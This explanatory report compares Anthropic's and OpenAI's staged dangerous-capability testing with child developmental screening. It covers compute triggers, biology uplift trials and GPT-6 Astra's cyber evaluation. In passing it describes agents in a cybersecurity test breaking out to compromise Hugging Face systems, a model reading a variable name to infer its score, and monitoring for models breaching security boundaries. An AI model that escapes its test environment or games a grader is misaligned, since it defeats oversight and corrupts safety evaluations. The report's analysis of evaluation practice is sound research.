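A fourfold gain means that a model does as well on the tests as the earlier model would have done with four times the training computation. A better algorithm that produced the same improvement counted equally. For finetuning and elicitation, Anthropic went by elapsed time, because it had no way to measure how much new techniques added. This rule also covered existing models, so an unchanged model could need a new test because people had found better ways to elicit its capabilities.

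Suppose Anthropic has fully tested model A. Model B shows a 2.5-fold gain over A, so it doesn't need a full test. Model C shows a twofold gain over B, but its gain over A is fivefold, so it does need one. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of twofold gains would never have triggered the first rule.

### A measure of change, not of danger

A parent who fills in the ASQ-3 reports on the same kinds of skills that a specialist would later examine, whereas Anthropic's first stage measured how much a model had improved since its last full test. A model could improve greatly and still be far from a dangerous ability, or cross a threshold after a small improvement if it had started close to it.

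If a capability threshold lies at a threefold gain over model A, the first stage does not flag a model that has crossed it with a 3.5-fold gain. The rule is safe only if the full test of A showed a margin of at least fourfold, plus whatever six months of better elicitation might add. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, which would have left a factor of 1.5 for elicitation. The company dropped that number in 2024 because evaluators could not yet predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Instead, staff made informal forecasts, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training of a model just below a threshold. Without a measured margin, nobody could calculate how many dangerous models the first stage would miss.

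Averaging could also hide a sharp improvement in one field, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted combination of datasets in fields such as coding and science. The ASQ-3 avoids this problem by setting a separate cut-off for each domain.

The rule probably saved little work on major new models, since most of them would be much more capable than the last. It was more useful for minor updates, which Anthropic could release without repeating every test.

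For automated AI research, the policy also included a more conventional screen. Staff tested whether a model could complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software tasks on its own. If it couldn't, Anthropic considered it below both AI-research thresholds. Like Microsoft's first-stage tests, this test measured a precursor of more dangerous abilities.

### The comprehensive assessment

In the second stage, staff had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible ways of improving a trained model.

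Staff began with threat models, which describe who might cause harm, how, and which steps they would need a model's help with. Staff also had to make a compelling case that they had not left out any threat carrying substantial risk. They then looked for strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and checked that low scores came from the model's limits and not from a badly designed test. If outside organisations had tested the same or a similar model, staff had to take those findings into account.

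Testers had to elicit as much capability from a model as a realistic attacker could. Anthropic assumed that attackers might bypass a model's safeguards or steal the model, so it required tests on versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise, testers could mistake a refusal for inability. They also had to consider how much an attacker might gain from extra tools, finetuning and expert prompting, and they forecast how much scores might rise before the next full assessment.

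Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month, while many families wait a year for an autism evaluation. Delays at a clinic leave the child waiting for help, whereas Anthropic itself had to wait to sell an unreleased model if the assessment was slow. But if the six-month rule triggered the assessment of a model already on the market, customers could keep using it in the meantime, and the public bore any risk.

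Staff wrote up their findings in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the case was good enough. Before deploying the model, they had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance.

### Doubt counted as a positive result

If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic acted as though the model had crossed it. The company then had to apply ASL-3 safeguards and run a follow-up assessment to check that the model didn't need ASL-4.

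Specialists who examine children use the opposite burden of proof from Anthropic's and diagnose a child only when the evidence supports it. Under a rule like Anthropic's, every child for whom the autism software Canvas Dx gave no definite answer would have counted as positive. That would be unreasonable for a diagnosis, but it makes sense for AI models, where a false positive leads to some unnecessary safeguards and missing a dangerous capability could help someone build a weapon.

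In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic anticipated a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk to its satisfaction. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, and the policy did not require it to do so. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

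When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged the cost of these safeguards reasonable. It also admitted substantial uncertainty about whether models that had approached its thresholds had passed them. Nobody can therefore say whether the activation was a true or false positive. Paediatric researchers can check an earlier diagnosis by re-examining the child at age 3, but Anthropic has no comparable reference standard.

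A developer that writes its own rules can also change what a positive result requires. In the same month as the activation, Anthropic revised the ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that hold a model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat depends on many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the revision made the standard easier to meet at the time Anthropic needed to meet it.

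Treating a model as dangerous helps only if its safeguards are switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic later admitted its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months, across 133 million exchanges with contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the same document, adds that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and revised its February rating of the risk upward.

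### Late and incomplete tests

When Anthropic introduced the two-stage rule in October 2024, it also published four ways in which it had fallen short of the 2023 policy. They still appear on Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026):

- Staff had finished the latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that they had used the time to improve elicitation.
- They had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
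- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic said that all four lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing elicitation techniques are more serious because they can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic thought substantial under-elicitation was unlikely, and began to track such gaps systematically. The page lists no late or incomplete tests under the two-stage rule.

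### Why Anthropic gave up the rule

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic explained that its capability levels had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected, creating what it called a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, its main example, Claude models now passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly. The tests could therefore no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time it ended.

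Models scored so high on the tests that the results no longer distinguished between them, a state called saturation. A questionnaire that flagged every child would be no more useful to a clinic. In Anthropic's case, the specialists' methods were also too slow and imprecise to resolve the question.

This ambiguity caused problems because the old rule put the burden of proof on Anthropic. A model that it could not clear needed the next level of safeguards. Anthropic could manage this for ASL-3, but it feared that it could not build the protection needed for later levels on its own. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made the higher levels easier to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also blamed governments' slow progress on AI safety.

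The same difficulty arose with AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed once it could no longer rule it out, and then to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. It had already begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same material.

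### Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced the two-stage rule with Risk Reports, which describe together the dangers of all its publicly deployed models and some that only its staff use. In each report, the company presents the evidence about the models' capabilities, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It also has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The first two reports appeared in February and August 2026.

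| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | Full test after six months of elicitation gains | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Trigger for a new model | Fourfold gain in effective compute | Public release of a "significantly more capable" model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| Time allowed | About a month, as a target | 30 days for an internal model |
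| If the evidence is unclear | Treat the model as above the threshold | Weigh the doubt in an overall judgement of risk |
| Outside review | Feedback from experts, usually after the decision | Required in some cases |

Anthropic gives no number for "significantly more capable", so readers cannot check whether a model should have triggered an extra analysis. They could, in principle, check for a fourfold gain. However, the new triggers also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. For such a model, the 30-day period starts when Anthropic decides that the model's risks significantly exceed those it has already analysed publicly. A regular Risk Report must also include any internal model that does large-scale research without human direction.

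These extra analyses can be part of a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a section on how the model changes the latest Risk Report. The card also covers automated biology tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. Anthropic therefore still uses both tests that take few resources and tests that take many, but its policy no longer has a fixed rule for skipping the second kind based on a model's results on the first.

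An outside organisation must review a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the new AI-research threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic has changed the definition twice since version 3.0 and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

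### Critics and defenders

Most of the argument over version 3.0 has been about what Anthropic must do when the risk is too high. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, but the new one does not. They think this makes the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without offering anything in return. Risk Reports still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself, and the conditions that require an outside review are narrow.

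Williams and Freund took a more favourable view of version 3.0, partly because the old promise was weaker than many people had believed. A footnote would have let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They also report Anthropic's argument that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. They concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise a company won't keep, and that the new reports add useful information about internal models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also defended it at length.

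When developers screen their own models, the incentive to pass them is a problem, because a developer may lose months of sales if its model fails. A paediatrician loses nothing when a child fails a questionnaire. The burden of proof in the old policy was meant to counter that incentive, although Anthropic's own executives decided whether the proof was sufficient.

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. The company was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", but it still rated the risk from automated research as low. Under version 2.2, this loss of confidence would have counted against the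 model, but under the new policy Anthropic discloses it and can keep the same rating.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, welcomed the report's coverage of both the total risk and the share that Anthropic adds. But he noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the analysis described the company's models as of 15 July, a month before publication, which is a long time at the current pace of progress. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an outside review, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

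Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, review parts of its Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outside readers can't easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for a companion study, *Independent Assessment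 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted this evidence because it might help competitors speed up their own work.

Williams and Freund had also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive did so in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit the speed of AI progress, and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

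## Biology tests: quick question sets and slow laboratory trials

In biology, Anthropic found that its models passed the quick tests, while slower studies were inconclusive. Other developers use similar stages. In the quick stage, software asks a model a set of biology questions and marks the answers. In the slow stage, people plan or carry out laboratory work with or without a model, and researchers measure the uplift, or how much the model helped. The question sets are useful as a screen only if a model's score predicts its uplift.

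### The question sets

The simplest question sets test knowledge. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable public model when it was released, scored 84.8%.

Other sets are closer to laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions on practical virology, with a focus on experiments that have gone wrong. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 16 combinations. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

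METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. It also beat every expert on question sets about molecular biology and dangerous pathogens. On a fourth set, about very rare knowledge, it beat all but one expert, who had answered only two questions.

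OpenAI uses the VCT questions and three other sets to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Each set has an indicative threshold, OpenAI's term for the score on an automated test that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. For three of the sets, the threshold is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The fourth set tests tacit knowledge, which people pick up from practice or colleagues and not from publications. Its threshold is the score experts would get by always giving their most common answer to each question.

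| Question set | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as wrong | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, but one of those results depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The company trains its models to decline some dangerous questions, and it counts each refusal as a correct answer to avoid underestimating the model. On the 60-question tacit-knowledge set, this added about 16 correct answers, which has the same effect as lowering the cut-off. SecureBio leaves out refused questions instead, but this can also distort a score. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused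 more than 90% of the pathogen set and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered.

### When the test flags every model

OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, and is considering retiring both. VCT scores are still rising and still differ between models, so that test isn't strictly saturated. But it has much the same problem as a screen, because leading models now score well above the experts whose scores set its cut-off.

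Suppose developers release 20 models, four of which would give a novice real help. A working test might flag those four and four others, so experts would examine eight models, half of them dangerous. If the test instead flags all 20, its sensitivity is 100%, but its specificity is zero and its positive predictive value is 20%, the same as for a model picked at random. The experts then have to examine every model, as they would without the test.

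Until recently, a low score was the most useful result. METR points out that when a model scored below experts, companies could use the result to help rule out danger. A model that can't work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to help a novice fix it. A high score is weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, because the novice still has to do the experiment.

Raising the cut-off doesn't solve this. Most children also score near the top of the ASQ-3, but its cut-off is far below their scores, where the test still separates children well. A developer could raise the VCT cut-off to 70%, a score no model in these tests has reached. But the present cut-off gets its meaning from expert performance, and no expert in SecureBio's comparison has scored even 52%. Only trials with people could show whether a model that scores 70% is more dangerous than one that scores 55%.

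### Uplift on paper

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found clear uplift on tasks done entirely on a computer. They gave 57 novices hard problems from eight biology sets, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices used only the internet, while others could also use several models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from midway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but those figures are odds ratios, and accuracy with the models was about three and a half times as high as without them.

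On the VCT, novices scored 5% without the models and 28% with them, while experts who could look things up but not use AI scored 22%. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the molecular biology set, the scores were 49% and 25%. A model's score on a question set can therefore overstate how much it helps a person, even when the person is answering the same written questions. Many participants checked the models' answers or doubted them, sometimes wrongly.

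Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that models might have helped most with finding it. Some model refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected the task. Another weakness of the headline result is that only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. The other 47 did the coding tasks, usually one each.

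Trials of earlier models had found less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two 2024 trials, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, that found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic measured 2.53-fold uplift for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Question-set scores rose over the same period, so they at least moved in the same direction as the results of the paper trials.

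### Uplift in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), produced different results. Active Site, a non-profit research group, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

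Participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks based on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used an AI model.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with models did so, as did five of the 76 without them.

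| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner than people without them. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group reached the step in 21 of the 22 cases. They made the pooled estimate in the last row after seeing how few people finished. According to that estimate, there is about an 86% chance that models help, and an effect larger than 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely.

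The trial was too small for a task this hard. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. These forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after the results came out.

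### Why high scores led to so little

The two research groups used many of the same models, so differences between model generations can't explain much of the gap. The tasks differed far more. A novice answering questions on a screen is done after submitting an answer, but a novice in a laboratory has to carry out many steps in a row, and an error in any of them can ruin the result.

For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice would have little way to tell. People with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a pipette. Some people also used the models poorly, and 40% of the model group never uploaded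 an image. But heavier use didn't predict success at growing cells.

It is too early to call the mid-2025 models false positives, even though they beat most experts on the quick tests and then gave no clear uplift in the laboratory. The trial is a weak reference standard because it can't separate a modest benefit from none. It also provides only a single case. Researchers can estimate the accuracy of a developmental questionnaire from thousands of children, but a laboratory trial tests one generation of models, however many people take part. To calculate a question set's sensitivity and specificity, researchers would have to run such trials on many generations, including models that fail the quick tests, and few funders would pay for those trials.

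### Do the tests measure the right danger?

Hong and colleagues argue that companies' question sets may overstate the practical danger, because experts write the questions in technical language and a novice may not know what to ask. OpenAI chose its four sets on the hypothesis that tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are a main obstacle for novices. The trial casts some doubt on this, because more than half of the people without a model managed to grow cells, which supposedly depends on such knowledge.

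In reply, one of the trial's authors, writing for METR, warns that trials can understate the danger because they measure the model and its user together, and users may improve or other companies may build better tools around the same model. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes one such tool, goggles with a camera that warn wearers before they pick up the wrong tube. The goggles could supply some of the visual guidance that the trial's participants sought on YouTube.

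Robots could also narrow the gap between screening scores and laboratory results. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that combine biology with programming. In three laboratory checks, a robot ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. When a robot does the physical work, a high screening score may predict the laboratory result much better than it did for Active Site's novices.

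Other critics object to the focus on novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that organised groups can turn information into practical ability more easily than lone amateurs, and that evaluators should report uplift separately for each kind of user. SecureBio's experts similarly judged that GPT-5.5 tends to give general direction but withhold practical detail, which probably limits its usefulness more for novices than for experienced scientists. METR's author accepts that the Active Site trial directly addressed only one threat, and wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts, although such trials are harder to staff and score. OpenAI does test whether its models could help experts, but it uses automated tasks.

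Outsiders often can't judge the company tests in detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares company reports with STREAM, a standard of 23 criteria for reporting such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA and 8 of 22 for another test. Taken together, the company reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the reporting on any single test generally met far fewer.

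### Trials that outlast their models

Four people spent more than a year preparing Active Site's trial, and participants began work on 26 June 2025. Those in the model group got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the last session. METR counts four new frontier models released during the trial. The results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after participants began.

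Developers usually have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to a planned release. Laboratory trials take longer, which Anthropic gave as one reason why they had not resolved its uncertainty about biology. By the time a trial ends, the developer may have already replaced the model it tested. Developmental screening doesn't have this problem, because a child who waits a year for an evaluation still gets a result about themselves.

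Money is less of an obstacle to laboratory trials than the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise the work. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for creating the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology question set. Adding another model to a trial already running costs little.

### Choosing without a timely trial

A developer can act on the flag alone. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it says laboratory studies might change its view. This approach risks false positives, which hinder legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, so professional biologists couldn't yet use it for research. A METR author nevertheless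 advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

Developers could also extrapolate from older models. A METR author proposes large trials about twice a year, which would help companies interpret the quick tests of models released in between. If a trial found little uplift and the next model scored only slightly higher on the quick tests, the developer could infer that the new model was probably not much more dangerous. The inference fails if the new model's ability jumps, and a saturated test would hide the jump. The proposal therefore applies only where a developer can reverse its decision, as when it hosts the model and can tighten the safeguards later. A developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

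Harder quick tests might make the screen useful again for a while. OpenAI has introduced three tests based on unpublished laboratory data, and kept one older test, to look for the more dangerous ability to help experts. GPT-6 Astra scored below the threshold on all four. But OpenAI admits that thresholds for the new tests are difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 experts to set them. If a task is hard for reasons unrelated to danger, a low score gives false reassurance. Software flaws can also raise scores. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, some versions of the model used the name of a variable to work out how many answers were correct. Harder tests may also soon become too easy, since every agent that Liu and colleagues tried already beat the median expert on all three of their tasks.

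Shorter trials fit a release schedule better but can easily miss real uplift. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI developer Reflection ran a small paper exercise to test whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and that the exercise involved no laboratory work and covered only one pathogen. A comparison with another model also measures only the risk added beyond that model, so it would show no difference between two equally dangerous models.

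Small laboratory trials are even less likely to detect a model's effect. If 7% of novices could finish the work unaided and 20% could with a model, there would be nearly a one-in-four chance that nobody in either group would finish in a trial with five people per group. Researchers could learn more from so few people by recording each step they complete, as Hong and colleagues did, although people who complete more steps may still never finish.

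## OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives, and the case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, splits testing into a quick stage and a slow one. The quick stage uses "scalable evaluations", automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous ability. The four biology question sets in the previous section are examples. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance. The slow stage consists of "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming, testing by outside organisations and laboratory studies.

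OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company emphasized automation because its tests had to keep pace with more frequent model improvements. Advances in reasoning had made these possible, sometimes without a major new training run. The Decoder notes that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, said automation had helped it strike "a good balance".

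### From a score to a decision

The framework covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

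Staff run all the automated tests on every model that the framework covers and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which has three options:

- It can find that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can find that the model has not crossed the threshold and recommend no further action.
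- It can order a deep dive if it needs more evidence.

Senior executives accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

A single low ASQ-3 score is enough for a referral, but a model that crosses an indicative threshold doesn't automatically get a deep dive. The group weighs the score along with its other information, including how sound the test was. It can act on a flag without a second stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in biology, or discount a flag from a poor test. This flexibility is useful, but it makes the screen hard to audit. Because people sometimes override the cut-offs, an outsider can't work out how often the cut-offs alone would have been right.

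Deep dives also check that the automated tests are "measuring the right things". They therefore serve as both the specialist evaluation of a flagged model and the reference standard for the screen. To use them as a reference standard, OpenAI would have to examine some models that passed, since any model the screen missed would be among them. In the framework, OpenAI promises periodic deep dives but doesn't require any on models that passed.

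### Models that can skip the tests

The framework applies to any new or updated model with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already dealt with. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and any system that can act on its own and substantially extends the frontier, even if only employees use it. It also covers major changes to how an existing model is released, such as letting customers finetune it.

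Minor updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate a larger one) count only if their capabilities have risen unexpectedly. According to a footnote, a distilled, finetuned or compressed version of a model that was below the High threshold ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

This exemption saves a lot of testing. It is reasonable for a compressed copy, which will rarely be more capable than the original, but riskier for finetuning, which can add skills. Someone also has to notice an unexpected gain before the tests that would measure it are run. For this, OpenAI must rely on something like surveillance, the informal monitoring that missed many delays when paediatricians used it alone. The footnote gives no figure for a significant gain, whereas Anthropic's old rule set the threshold at a fourfold increase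 in effective compute. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies.

### Astra from flag to release

The framework's hardest test so far came in August 2026, with a model then known only as Astra. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High because it could find flaws and parts of an attack but met neither condition for Critical.

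OpenAI was already under pressure from the July break-out, in which agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of preliminary tests and the views of experts. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would also slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI acted before it had a firm answer, much as a doctor refers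 a flagged child for help before the diagnosis.

Because experts contributed to this first judgement, nobody outside the company can tell whether the automated tests alone would have raised the flag.

The precautions delayed work and required more computing power. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) was still on hold, and many other tasks were waiting for more secure systems. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. If an alert suggested that a model had broken a critical security boundary, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

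OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so, and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. The model went on sale two days later as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI at first limited its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, describes further safeguards, including monitoring customers' use for signs that the model was acting without authorisation.

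The second stage took 25 days from the public announcement. OpenAI could move quickly because it had only one model to examine, could assign its own experts immediately and had a strong commercial reason to finish. That reason is also a source of bias, since the company that wanted to sell the model decided whether its safeguards were good enough.

### The uninformative perfect score

One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs the code on web pages. The test gives the model a description of each flaw and its fix, then measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%.

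Astra's perfect score showed that it was good at such tasks, but not how good. It reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the test could not have measured any further gain from more effort or a better model.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include a test's questions or answers. A contaminated model can score well from memory without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The flaws in ExploitBench were public, and people write about such flaws online. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and built a working attack on that one.

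Even without contamination, a perfect score on ExploitBench would not have shown that the model had Critical capability, because the test supplies the flaw and the first condition for Critical capability requires a model to find new ones.

OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws in the same software, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. The table's scores for this test and two others come from OpenAI's launch materials, as listed by Penligent, a security vendor. The last row comes from OpenAI's system card.

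| Test | Material | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 published flaws | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, newer version | 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| SRE-Bench | 262 puzzles made from privately written programs | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 targets, all but one with previously unknown flaws | 45.5% | 4.5% |

The newer version separates the two models much better. Astra's score is more than three times Sol's, compared with about 1.3 times on the original. That makes the newer version a more useful screen, even though both models score lower on it.

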